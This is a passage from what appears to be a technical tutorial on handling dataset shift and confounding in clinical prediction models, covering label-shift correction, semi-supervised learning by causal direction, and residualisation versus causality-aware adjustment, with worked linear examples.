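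Another method uses the model's probabilities without turning them into labels. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with missing data. We start from the training prevalence, average the model's probabilities over the new patients to get a new prevalence, use it to correct each patient's probability, and repeat until the prevalence stops changing. In the example with the sign, the prevalence starts at 50%, falls to 30% after one round and 20% after two, and settles at 10%.

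Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that EM did better than the confusion matrix in earlier comparisons, provided the classifier was calibrated first. EM averages the probabilities of every class, so it needs all of them to be accurate. Their own method doesn't. It counts the predicted classes among the most confident cases to get a first estimate of the prevalence. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the current estimate and adding the predicted class to the count. This method consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. But it relies on the classifier being confident and right about most cases, which is easier to achieve with handwritten digits than with early pneumonia.

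All of these methods give a single estimate of prevalence, which an analyst may then treat as exact. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, showed that this can make prediction sets unreliable. A prediction set is a list of possible labels built to contain the true one a fixed proportion of the time, here 90%. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, sets based on the estimated prevalence contained the true label less than 90% of the time. Larger samples did not always fix this when the shift was extreme.

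Li and colleagues put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share, then keep every set of prevalences consistent with all the intervals. In the two-class example, suppose the intervals are 75% to 85% for t, 8% to 12% for f, and 15% to 19% for r. The prevalence could then be anywhere from 4% to 16%. For a patient with the sign, the probability of disease would be between 0.25 and 0.61, compared with 0.47 under the single prevalence estimate of 10%.

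Li and colleagues also tested the method on photographs from self-driving cars, with Singapore as the training data and Boston as the new population. Even prediction sets built with the true class frequencies contained the right label less than 90% of the time, which suggests that more than the frequencies differed between the two cities. Sets based on the intervals stayed above 90%, but only because the intervals were wide enough to absorb part of the error. They warn that the intervals narrow as the sample grows, so more data can make a violated assumption more harmful.

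### Adding a measured confounder

With a confounder A, the piece we can hope to transfer is P(X|Y, A), and Bayes' rule within each group gives

P(Y|X, A) ∝ P(X|Y, A) P(Y|A)

The relevant prevalence is now P(Y|A), the prevalence in each group. An analyst who knows the group prevalences in the new population can use them directly. For a model that uses both X and A, this means applying the earlier odds correction separately in each group.

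The hospital that scanned mainly sick women and healthy men shows why the groups need separate corrections. In its records, 90 of 135 women and 10 of 460 men had the disease, compared with 10% of each sex in the population. Suppose again that the sign appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, for both sexes:

| Patient with the sign | Model trained on the hospital's records | One correction for overall prevalence | Separate correction for each sex |
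|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 94% | 90% | 47% |
| Man | 15% | 9% | 47% |

The overall prevalence in the records is 17%, so a single correction to 10% lowers everyone's probability. Men's probabilities should rise instead, because the disease is rarer among men in the records than among men in the population.

The group prevalences have to describe the people doctors will use the model on. A disease register may show that 10% of men in a region have the disease, but the men a hospital chooses to scan are usually more likely to have it.

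Sometimes nobody knows the group prevalences in the new population, or A is missing from the new records. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) treats each combination of Y and A as a single label, such as "sick woman" or "healthy man". If P(X|Y, A) is stable, the change in this combined label is ordinary label shift. The method trains a classifier to predict the combination from X, uses EM on unlabelled cases to estimate how common each combination is in the new population, applies the Bayes correction, and adds up the probabilities over A to get the probability of each outcome.

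They tested this on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the outcome and sex as the confounder. They trained the models on a sample in which the outcome and sex were strongly correlated, then tested them on 21 samples in which the correlation ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. An uncorrected model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Models trained to be unaffected by the correlation performed about equally well on all the samples. The adapted model did better than both, and its advantage over the unaffected models was largest when sex and the outcome were strongly correlated in either direction. Sex then helps predict the outcome, and it is easy to detect from an X-ray. A simple classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for the outcome.

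Sun and colleagues created the shift by resampling one dataset, which keeps P(X|Y, A) the same and so favours the method. Among four standard image and text benchmarks, adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on the one whose mix of groups changed most. It lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.0% on a set of online comments where the largest group had become even larger, which favoured the ordinary model. The method also needs A for the training cases, and a rule against using sex or race in a prediction would sometimes forbid the method. Including more variables in A makes a stable P(X|Y, A) more plausible, but leaves fewer training cases for each combination.

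### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled cases can also improve the model itself, even without a shift. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones from the same population. Whether it should work depends on the causal direction, because unlabelled cases give information only about P(X), the distribution of the inputs.

In an anticausal task, P(X) is a mixture of the inputs that sick and healthy people produce:

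P(X) = Σ P(X|Y = y) P(Y = y)

Suppose a blood marker averages 2 in healthy people and 6 in sick people, and varies by about 1 either way within each group. Ten labelled patients give only a rough estimate of the two averages. A histogram of 10,000 unlabelled patients would show one hump at 2 and another at 6, and the analyst would need labels mainly to learn which hump is the sick group. In a causal task, where the inputs cause the outcome, unlabelled inputs don't give this kind of information. Knowing exactly how many cigarettes people smoke does not tell us how many smokers will develop heart disease.

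Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by reanalysing other researchers' published results. One study had compared six classifiers on 26 datasets with and without self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled cases and then trains on them. Self-training did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal datasets, but it did on several of the others. In a separate comparison of regression methods, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

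These results are in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest this test can give with seven datasets, so it means only that all seven improved. The p-value of 0.6523 does not show that the gain in causal tasks is zero, because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a small gain. Only three of the 26 datasets are causal, which is very few.

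The sorting was also subjective. Schölkopf and colleagues decided which datasets were causal from descriptions that were sometimes incomplete, although for the regression datasets they did so before analysing the results. They put anticausal and confounded datasets into one category, and a dataset qualified if at least one input was an effect of the outcome or shared a hidden cause with it. A gain in this category therefore cannot show that the outcome causes the inputs. The theoretical reason for combining the two is that a hidden common cause affects both P(X) and P(Y|X) and can make one informative about the other.

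Jin and colleagues' larger comparison of language tasks, described earlier, also found bigger gains in anticausal tasks than in causal ones (p = 0.011). They note that the comparison may suffer from selection bias, because researchers have put more effort into some tasks than others. They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and added noise to whichever version was to be the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by 38 points in both anticausal tasks, and by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal ones. But the anticausal models had more room to improve, because they started from about 8 points and the causal ones from 17 to 19.

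Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that when the inputs include both causes and effects of the disease, the useful information in unlabelled records is in P(X_E|X_C), the distribution of the effects given the causes. Standard methods cluster all the inputs together, so the clusters may reflect a risk factor instead of the disease. In one constructed example, this causes them to misclassify almost half the cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead fit one curve predicting the effects from the causes among the sick and another among the healthy. They give each unlabelled patient the label of the curve that fits best, starting with the closest match and refitting the curves as they go.

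With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, their method classified 71.9% of patients correctly on a heart disease dataset, compared with 52.6% for ordinary logistic regression, and 65.9% against 62.6% on a diabetes dataset. It was the only method they tried that beat logistic regression on all five datasets, three of which were simulated. Unlabelled data may not explain the whole gain, since a model that used the split into causes and effects but no unlabelled patients scored 66.9% on the diabetes data.

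Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the argument to any known causal graph. They train a separate generator for each step of the graph, use the generators to create artificial labelled cases, and train a classifier on both the real and artificial cases. They also note that other researchers have since proved Schölkopf and colleagues' conjecture for one class of models.

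Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, used Bayesian statistics to analyse learning in the causal direction. In their model, θ describes the distribution of the causes and ψ describes the mechanism that turns causes into effects. Extra unlabelled causes improve the estimate of θ, but once θ is known they add no information about ψ. If the analyst's prior beliefs about θ and ψ are independent, the extra causes do not change the estimate of ψ.

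Unlabelled data can change the estimate of ψ if the prior links θ and ψ. In one of Geiger and Kern's examples, the prior gives both numbers a mean of 0 and a correlation of 0.75. An analyst who learns from unlabelled data that θ is 1 will then expect ψ to be 0.75 before seeing any effects, solely because of the prior. In simulations where the true values were independent, a correlated prior slowed learning, and adding more unlabelled causes slowed it further. The result follows from assuming that cause and mechanism are independent, so it is not evidence that they are independent in any real dataset.

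Unlabelled causes can still be useful in practice. They show which inputs are common in the population, so a model that cannot fit every case well can concentrate on the common ones and make fewer errors on average. Geiger and Kern add that unlabelled causes may help a neural network learn a better representation of complicated inputs such as speech or text, which may explain the small gains in some causal language tasks.

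## Deciding whether to adjust for a confounder, and for which variables

The Bayes correction changes a model's probabilities but not its inputs. Adjusting for a confounder goes further because it removes information that helps the model predict the outcome in the training data. This often makes the model less accurate on patients like those it trained on, so the analyst needs a reason to adjust.

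### The case against adjusting

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) advises against removing confounding from predictive models. It cites a textbook in which Hernán and Robins say that the concept of confounding does not apply to pure prediction. Confounding matters when estimating a treatment's effect because it creates associations that the treatment did not cause, but a predictive model can use any association. Fever, for instance, is useful to doctors whether it results from an illness or itself causes harm.

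Dockès and colleagues tested the advice on simulated patients. Age raised the risk of a disease and affected two measurements, which the disease also shifted slightly. The training patients were mostly young and the new patients were older. A flexible classifier trained on the raw measurements still worked well on the older patients, but a linear one did not. The researchers then regressed the measurements on age and used the residuals instead. This removed most of the difference between the sick and the healthy, and both classifiers did poorly on young and old patients.

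They found the same with real data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes with a different mix of ages from the training group. Regressing out age made the predictions worse in every comparison.

In both tests, however, only the age distribution P(A) changed. The simulation kept the risk of disease at each age fixed, and sampling one cohort by age should leave the share of smokers at each age the same. P(Y|X, A) depends on P(X|Y, A) and P(Y|A), so if neither changes, a model given the patient's age stays correct when the age distribution shifts. Age was therefore reliable information in these tests, and removing it could only make predictions worse. The tests also covered only one adjustment, residualisation, which removes everything in the inputs that varies with age, including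 part of the effect of the disease.

### When the link between confounder and outcome changes

Chaibub Neto accepts that there is no need to adjust if the confounding is stable and improves the predictions, but argues that confounding caused by selection tends to differ from one dataset to the next.

*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals. Race affects both the risk of a disease and its symptoms, and these effects are the same everywhere. One hospital treats most of the severe cases in a mostly white city, so its records contain unusually many white patients with severe disease. The other does the same in a mostly non-white city, so its records have an excess of severely ill non-white patients. A model trained at the first hospital learns a link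 between race and severity that is reversed at the second.

The linear example X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise shows what such a reversal can cost. If the noise has variance 0.35, then in the training data, where A and Y have a correlation of 0.6,

Var(X) = 0.5² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.35 = 1.00

Cov(X, Y) = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74

The best linear prediction of Y from X is therefore 0.74X. The mean squared error of any prediction bX is

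Var(Y) + b² Var(X) − 2b Cov(X, Y)

which in the training data is 1 + 0.74² − 2 × 0.74² = 0.45. At a hospital where the correlation is −0.6, Var(X) falls to 0.52 and Cov(X, Y) to 0.26. The same model then has an error of 1 + 0.74² × 0.52 − 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.90. Always guessing the mean of Y gives an error of 1.00, so the model has lost most of its value.

An obvious remedy is to give the model A as an extra input. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, describe this as an alternative to regressing age and gender out of brain images. In the training data, Cov(X, A) = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, and the best weights b on X and c on A solve

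b + 0.70c = 0.74

0.70b + c = 0.60

This gives b = 0.627 and c = 0.161. The training error is 1 − 0.627 × 0.74 − 0.161 × 0.60 = 0.44, slightly better than before. When the correlation is −0.6, Cov(X, A) is 0.10 and the error is

1 + 0.627² × 0.52 + 0.161² + 2 × 0.627 × 0.161 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.627 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.161 × 0.60 = 1.12

which is worse than always guessing the mean.

| Correlation of A and Y at the new hospital | Error using X alone | Error using X and A |
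|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as in training) | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| −0.6 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

Adding A helps only while the correlation stays above about 0.53. Even then the gain is tiny, because X already contains much of the information in A.

The weight on A corrects X for A's contribution and also lets the model use A as direct evidence about Y. A model refitted at the hospital with the correlation of −0.6 would predict 0.627X − 0.663A, again with an error of 0.44. The weight on X is the same as before because P(X|Y, A) has not changed, so the original model fails there only because of its weight on A. An analyst who knows the new P(Y|A) can fix this with the correction for group prevalences. Otherwise, the analyst can remove A's contribution from X, which raises the training error but makes the error independent of the correlation.

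Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested this in simulations with five inputs and one confounder. The covariance of the confounder and the outcome was 0.8 in training and ranged from 0.8 to −0.8 across nine test sets, while the effects of both on the inputs stayed fixed. The adjusted model's error was much more stable than the unadjusted model's, provided the researchers also adjusted the test inputs.

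They then used accelerometer recordings from a mobile health study to detect Parkinson's disease, with age as the confounder. One test set had the same link between age and disease as the training data, and the other had the opposite link. Performance dropped considerably less on the reversed set when they adjusted the inputs of both the training and the test cases. The researchers built the reversal themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such reversals happen.

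All of this relies on P(X|Y, A) staying the same. In *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, Chaibub Neto (2020) argues that in diagnosis this distribution changes much less often than the link between A and Y, because a change would require physiological differences between the training patients and the new ones. The paper's example is new patients whose symptoms are more or less severe than those of training patients with the same age, gender and disease status.

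Such differences in severity may be more common than this suggests, especially when the label records only "sick" or "healthy". Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that patients in hospital are usually sicker than those who visit a family doctor, so a model developed in a hospital may give the wrong probabilities in primary care. Adjusting for age and sex would not correct this. It also would not help in their hypothetical case of a sepsis model that fails because the new hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, where the solution is to recalibrate the measurements.

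### Which variables to adjust for

A variable is worth adjusting for if its link to the outcome may change between training and use. The causal graph helps because it shows where the link comes from.

**Common causes.** Age affects both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the size of the brain. If a 75-year-old is equally likely to have the disease at both hospitals, age is useful evidence and can be an input. Adjusting for age makes sense when the probability of disease at a given age, P(Y|A), may differ between the hospitals. For instance, one hospital may see old patients only if their families have noticed memory problems, or a prevention programme may have lowered the risk in one age group.

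When selection links a variable to the outcome, the analyst should expect the link to change, because another hospital will usually select patients differently. But selection on both A and Y does not always create a link. Suppose a hospital admits 80% of severe and 10% of mild cases among white patients, and 40% and 5% among other patients. Admission multiplies the odds that a case is severe by eight in both groups, so the odds ratio between the groups is the same as in the city. The link changes if the hospital's preference for severe cases is stronger in one group, and the two-hospital example needs something like this to produce a reversal.

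Adjustment cannot help if selection removed all variation in the confounder. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people scanned had to be smokers and could not have had recent problems such as pneumonia. A model trained on their scans might mistake signs of another disease for cancer, but we cannot estimate an adjustment because the data include no patients with such diseases.

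**Consequences of the outcome.** Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The drain did not cause the collapse, but it meets the path definition of a confounder because the disease affects whether a patient has a drain, and the drain affects the image. In the linear example, A could be a treatment that doctors choose partly because of Y, without changing any number in the table. The correlation between A and Y would then change if doctors changed their treatment policy. It would disappear if they used the model on undiagnosed patients, since none of them would have a drain.

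Fluid in the lung is also a consequence of pneumonia, but adjusting for it would be a mistake, because the X-ray reveals the pneumonia through the fluid. The link between pneumonia and fluid is biological, so it should be much the same everywhere, whereas the link between a collapsed lung and a drain depends on what doctors decide to do.

Butler and colleagues describe two similar cases. In one, dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they photograph it, and some doctors and clinics do this more than others. A model can learn to predict melanoma from the ink. The analyst can edit the ink out of the photographs instead of using a regression.

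The other case is predicting whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, with a prescription for the drug donepezil as one of the inputs. If a clinic prescribes it only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is close. A model trained on that clinic's data would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the earliest signs.

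**Variables that affect only the inputs.** In another simulation by Dockès and colleagues, the task is to predict a tumour's volume from a CT scan. The dose of contrast agent, which makes tissue clearer in the scan, affects the image but is unrelated to the tumour's volume. Removing the dose's effect reduces the noise without losing information about the tumour. If X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise as before, but A is independent of Y, the error using X alone is 1 − 0.5²/0.76 = 0.67. Removing A's contribution lowers it to 1 − 0.5²/0.60 = 0.58, and adding A as an input gives the same error.

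The dose can cause a shift even though it is independent of the tumour. If the training data include few low-dose patients, the model learns what tumours look like at high doses and underestimates their tumours. A model that accounts for the recorded dose avoids this.

A mark that identifies the hospital may look harmless but can be linked to the outcome. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) mentions watermarks on heart tracings. If heart disease is more common at one hospital than another, a model can use the watermark to predict the disease.

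Some variables affect only the outcome, as when family history raises the risk of a disease without changing how the disease looks on a scan. Family history then affects the image only through the disease, so it is not a confounder and there is nothing to remove from the image. It can be an extra input if P(Y|A) is stable.

Sometimes an input itself is unstable. Butler and colleagues give the example of predicting lung cancer from weight loss. If doctors began screening younger people and people who have never smoked, they would find some cancers earlier, when patients had lost less weight. The relationship between cancer and weight loss would then change, so it is safer to rely on other inputs. But Butler and colleagues add that unstable inputs may still be useful, because the error they introduce may be small.

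### Keeping only the causes of the outcome

Some researchers recommend the simpler rule of using only inputs that cause the outcome. The rule comes from causal prediction, where P(Y|X) should stay the same from one population to the next. Ploddi and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on making clinical prediction models work in new populations, including a 2020 paper by Piccininni and others that proposed this rule. They conclude that it suits prognosis but not diagnosis, where the inputs are effects of the disease.

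In a purely anticausal task, the rule leaves the model no inputs, so it can only predict the average risk for every patient and can't tell patients apart. In the linear example, its error is 1.00 at every hospital, which is lower than the 1.12 that the model using X and A gets when the correlation reverses.

If A is a cause of Y, the rule would keep A and drop X, giving the prediction 0.6A and a training error of 0.64. If selection then reversed the correlation to −0.6, the error would be 1 + 0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.08. The rule requires P(Y|A) to be stable, but selection on the outcome changes P(Y|A) even when A causes Y.

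Another rule in the review is to use the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. The blanket contains the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In the linear example, the blanket is X and A. Predicting from both gave the lowest error in training, but after a reversal it did worse than guessing the mean.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causes-only rule on 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, death in hospital, income and voting. Each dataset covered several populations, so they could train models on some and test on another. They sorted the inputs using published research and their own judgement. For diabetes, the clear causes included education and past smoking, and the effects included high blood pressure and heart disease. They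 put obesity in a wider group of "arguably causal" inputs because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain.

Models that used all the inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the old and the new populations, allowing for statistical error. Models that used only the arguably causal inputs came next. On seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes often did little more than predict the most common label. Five tasks had inputs that were clearly effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new population in all five. Models that used only the effects did no better than predicting one label for everybody, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population.

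Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few wrongly sorted inputs could explain the result by dropping inputs one at a time and by trying 500 random sets of inputs per task. The only exception was the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Leaving out the input that records which skill the question tested made predictions more accurate in the new population, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

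This is strong evidence against discarding the effects of the outcome, at least for tabular data about people. It is weaker evidence about adjustment, because the study compared sets of inputs and did not test removing a confounder's influence from them. Some of the causal sets were also very small. In the two intensive care tasks, they contained 5 of 7,491 inputs, so models using them would probably have predicted less accurately even without any shift.

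Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the variables works so well. They argue that if each population is a reweighted version of the others, with no kind of case missing, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, or if the inputs almost determine the outcome, but not in general. In the earlier pneumonia example, the training data and the clinic differed only in the proportions of sick and healthy patients. The probability of disease for a patient with the sign was 0.89 in the training data and 0.30 in the clinic, so the best guess changed from sick to healthy.

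### How large the shift has to be

The theory behind the causes-only rule concerns the worst case, in which the inputs may change by any amount. With smaller changes, a model that uses unstable inputs can be the best choice. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work through a simplified skin cancer example in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* The outcome Y is the sum of two causes, genetic predisposition and sun exposure, plus noise. Two symptoms each equal Y plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the average of one symptom rises by t for reasons unrelated to the cancer, while the other symptom stays stable.

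| Inputs | Mean squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The last row follows because the best prediction gives each symptom a weight of 1/3, so a rise of t in one symptom moves the prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error. Using all the variables is best if t is below about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. Using only the causes is never best here, because the stable symptom always adds information.

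An analyst usually does not know t, but may have a few labelled cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues propose training one model for each plausible set of inputs on the plentiful old data, then discarding those that predict the new cases badly. They also fit a model to the new cases alone and keep only candidates close to it, so that the old data cannot make the result much worse.

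They proved that the number of new cases needed to choose between two models is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new population, with a minimum that grows with the number of inputs. No method can reliably choose the better model with far fewer cases. When t = 3, the model that uses all the inputs has an error of 1.33 and the stable model has an error of 0.50, so Δ is 0.83 and 1/Δ is about 1. When t = 1, the errors are 0.44 and 0.50, and 1/Δ is 18. In their simulations, four labelled cases were enough when the shift was large, but at medium shifts the method did worse than the stable model. With eight cases, it came much closer.

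The proofs cover linear models, and it is still hard to know which sets of inputs are stable. In an experiment on gene activity, where many of the causes were unmeasured, a standard test for stable sets accepted none, so the researchers had to start from all 512 possible sets. The result still helps somebody deciding whether to adjust. If you can't tell from a few dozen labelled patients at the new hospital whether the adjusted or the unadjusted model is better, choosing the wrong one should make predictions only slightly worse there, though the difference may be larger at the next hospital.

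## Removing a measured confounder from the inputs by regression

We can adjust for a measured confounder by estimating how much it contributes to each input and subtracting that contribution. To detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, for example, we could estimate how much a brain shrinks per year of age and correct each scan for the patient's age. But the sick patients in the training data are usually older than the healthy ones, so the regression has to separate the shrinkage due to age from the shrinkage due to the disease. Residualisation and causality-aware adjustment estimate the effect of age differently, and in an anticausal task only causality-aware adjustment keeps the whole effect of the disease.

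### The two algorithms

Residualisation regresses the inputs on the confounders alone. It is a standard step in brain imaging, where researchers often call it "regressing out" a confounder. For one confounder A, it works as follows:

1. In the training data, regress each input X on A and record the coefficient ω.
2. Replace each training input with X − ωA and train the model on the new inputs.
3. For a new patient, calculate X − ωA and give the result to the model.

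*Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* estimates ω by fitting the regression on the training patients in each round of cross-validation, then applies it to the held-out patients. Chaibub Neto instead fits the regression to the training and test inputs together. The choice of data matters when the link between A and Y changes, because ω depends on that link.

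Causality-aware adjustment, which Chaibub Neto proposed, includes the outcome in the regression:

1. In the training data, regress each input X on both A and Y, and record the coefficient of A, written θ.
2. Replace each training input with X − θA and train the model on the new inputs.
3. For a new patient, calculate X − θA with the same θ and give the result to the model.

The analyst needs the diagnosis only to fit the regression in the first step, so the adjustment also works for patients whose diagnosis is unknown. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* interprets the adjusted input as a counterfactual, the value we would have seen for the same patient if age did not affect the brain.

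With many inputs, we adjust each one separately. We need to know which variables are confounders, but not how they are related or how the inputs affect one another, because in a linear model those links only make the regressions' error terms correlated.

The same arithmetic works for some consequences of the outcome, such as the chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung. We regress the X-ray features on both the drain and the collapsed lung, then subtract the drain's contribution. This leaves the collapsed lung's effect on the image by every route except the drain.

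### Why residualisation removes part of the signal

In the linear example, X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise, and A and Y have a correlation of 0.6. Regressing X on A alone gives the coefficient

ω = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

The 0.4 is the effect of age on the scan. The other 0.3 is an effect of the disease, which the regression attributes to age because older patients are more often sick. Subtracting 0.7A leaves

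X − 0.7A = 0.5Y − 0.3A + noise = 0.5(Y − 0.6A) + noise

Y − 0.6A is the part of the outcome that age does not predict. Residualisation has therefore removed the effect of age, along with the part of the disease signal that age predicts.

Regressing X on both A and Y gives the coefficients 0.4 and 0.5, so causality-aware adjustment leaves

X − 0.4A = 0.5Y + noise

To write the same calculation in general terms, let γ be the effect of Y on X, θ the effect of A on X, and ρ the correlation between A and Y, where A and Y each have variance 1.

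| Input | Covariance with Y | In the linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | γ + θρ | 0.74 |
| Residualised | γ(1 − ρ²) | 0.32 |
| Causality-aware | γ | 0.50 |

The raw input has the highest covariance here because it includes the 0.24 that comes from age. Residualisation removes that 0.24, but it also removes 0.18 that comes from the disease.

Chaibub Neto proved a version of this for any number of confounders. The factor 1 − ρ² becomes 1 − R², where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the confounders together predict. Because R² is between 0 and 1, the covariance after residualisation is never larger in absolute value than after causality-aware adjustment. Residualisation also loses more of the signal with each added confounder that helps predict the outcome. The result holds for large samples and does not require the true relationships to be linear.

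To see what this costs in accuracy, we can use the fact that the best linear prediction of Y from one input Z has the error 1 − Cov(Z, Y)² / Var(Z). With noise variance σ², the errors are

residualised: 1 − γ²(1 − ρ²)² / (σ² + γ²(1 − ρ²))

causality-aware: 1 − γ² / (σ² + γ²)

In the linear example σ² is 0.35, so the residualised error is 1 − 0.32²/0.51 = 0.80 and the causality-aware error is 1 − 0.50²/0.60 = 0.58. If the correlation between age and disease in the training data were 0.9, the residualised error would be 0.98, barely better than predicting the mean of Y for every patient, while the causality-aware error would still be 0.58. Chaibub Neto proved that causality-aware adjustment has the lower error for one and two inputs and conjectured that the same is true for more.

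The model must not receive A as an input after the adjustment. Any weighted sum of X − 0.4A and A is also a weighted sum of X and A. A linear model given both would therefore make the same predictions as the earlier model that used the raw X and A, which failed when the correlation reversed.

### Errors when the link between confounder and outcome changes

The table gives the errors of models trained where the correlation between A and Y is 0.6. Residualisation has two columns because we can either keep the training coefficient of 0.7 or fit a new ω to the new hospital's inputs.

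| Correlation of A and Y at the new hospital | X alone | Residualised, ω from training | Residualised, ω refitted | Causality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as in training) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| −0.6 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The causality-aware error stays the same because the adjusted input, 0.5Y + noise, does not contain A. The raw input gives a lower error while the correlation stays above about 0.25, so the adjustment is worthwhile only if the analyst expects a fairly large change in the correlation.

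Residualising with the old coefficient does surprisingly well when the correlation reverses, but only by luck. The residualised input still contains −0.3A, and a negative weight on age is right at a hospital where older patients are less often sick. If the correlation rose to 0.9 instead, the error would be 0.88.

Causality-aware adjustment also has a more general justification. The balanced population is the hypothetical population in which A and Y are independent and everything else is unchanged. In the linear example, Var(X) would be 0.76 there, Cov(X, Y) would be 0.5 and Cov(X, A) would be 0.4. The best weights b on X and c on A solve

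0.76b + 0.4c = 0.5

0.4b + c = 0

The second equation gives c = −0.4b, so b = 0.5/0.60 = 0.833 and c = −0.333. The best linear prediction is 0.833(X − 0.4A), which is the causality-aware model. We can therefore learn the best linear model for the balanced population from unbalanced data.

The error of a linear model with fixed weights on X and A changes linearly with the correlation, and no such model has an error below 0.58 at a correlation of 0. So if a model's error is below 0.58 at one correlation, it must be above 0.58 at the correlation of the same size and opposite sign. For example, residualisation with the old coefficient has an error of 0.49 at a correlation of −0.6 and 0.80 at a correlation of 0.6.

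We get these results only if we adjust the new patients' inputs as well as the training inputs. If we trained on X − 0.4A but applied the weight of 0.833 to raw scans, the error would be 0.69 when the correlation is 0 and 0.93 when it is −0.6. *Towards causality-aware predictions* makes this point against methods that correct only the training data.

Chaibub Neto also compared the two adjustments in simulations, testing the same trained models on nine test sets that differed in the confounder's variance and its covariance with the outcome. The causality-aware error was fairly stable, while the residualised error varied widely. In another simulation, the outcome's variance also rose from 1 to 3 across the test sets. Both errors then changed, but the causality-aware error changed much less.

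Causality-aware adjustment does not correct for a change in how common the outcome is. But after we subtract the confounder's effect from the inputs, the distribution of the adjusted inputs given Y no longer depends on A. A change in prevalence is then ordinary label shift, and the Bayes correction described earlier applies to the adjusted model.

### The same data with the arrow reversed

Whether 0.4A or 0.7A is the right amount to subtract depends on the causal direction, which the correlations do not reveal. In the linear example, the correlation is 0.74 between X and Y, 0.6 between A and Y, and 0.7 between X and A. If Y causes X, as with Alzheimer's disease and a brain scan, the equation is

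X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise

Now let X be how much a person has smoked in their life, Y the damage to their arteries, and A their age again. Smoking causes the damage. Older people have had more time to smoke, and age also damages the arteries in other ways. The following equations give exactly the same three correlations:

X = 0.7A + noise

Y = 0.627X + 0.161A + noise

In this case, age contributes 0.7A to the input. Residualisation subtracts exactly that and leaves how much more or less a person has smoked than is typical for their age. Regressing the damage on this residual gives a slope of 0.32/0.51 = 0.627, which is the true effect of smoking.

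Causality-aware adjustment would give the wrong slope here because it conditions on an effect of the input. Arterial damage is a collider between smoking and age. Among people with the same damage, the older ones have probably smoked less than we would expect from their age alone, because age accounts for more of their damage. The regression of smoking on age and damage therefore gives age a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.7. Subtracting 0.4A leaves 0.3A in the input, and the slope becomes 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, about a third too high.

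| | Y causes X | X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Age's part of X | 0.4A | 0.7A |
| Regress X on | A and Y | A alone |
| Error from using the other regression | Removes part of the outcome's effect | Leaves part of the confounder in X |

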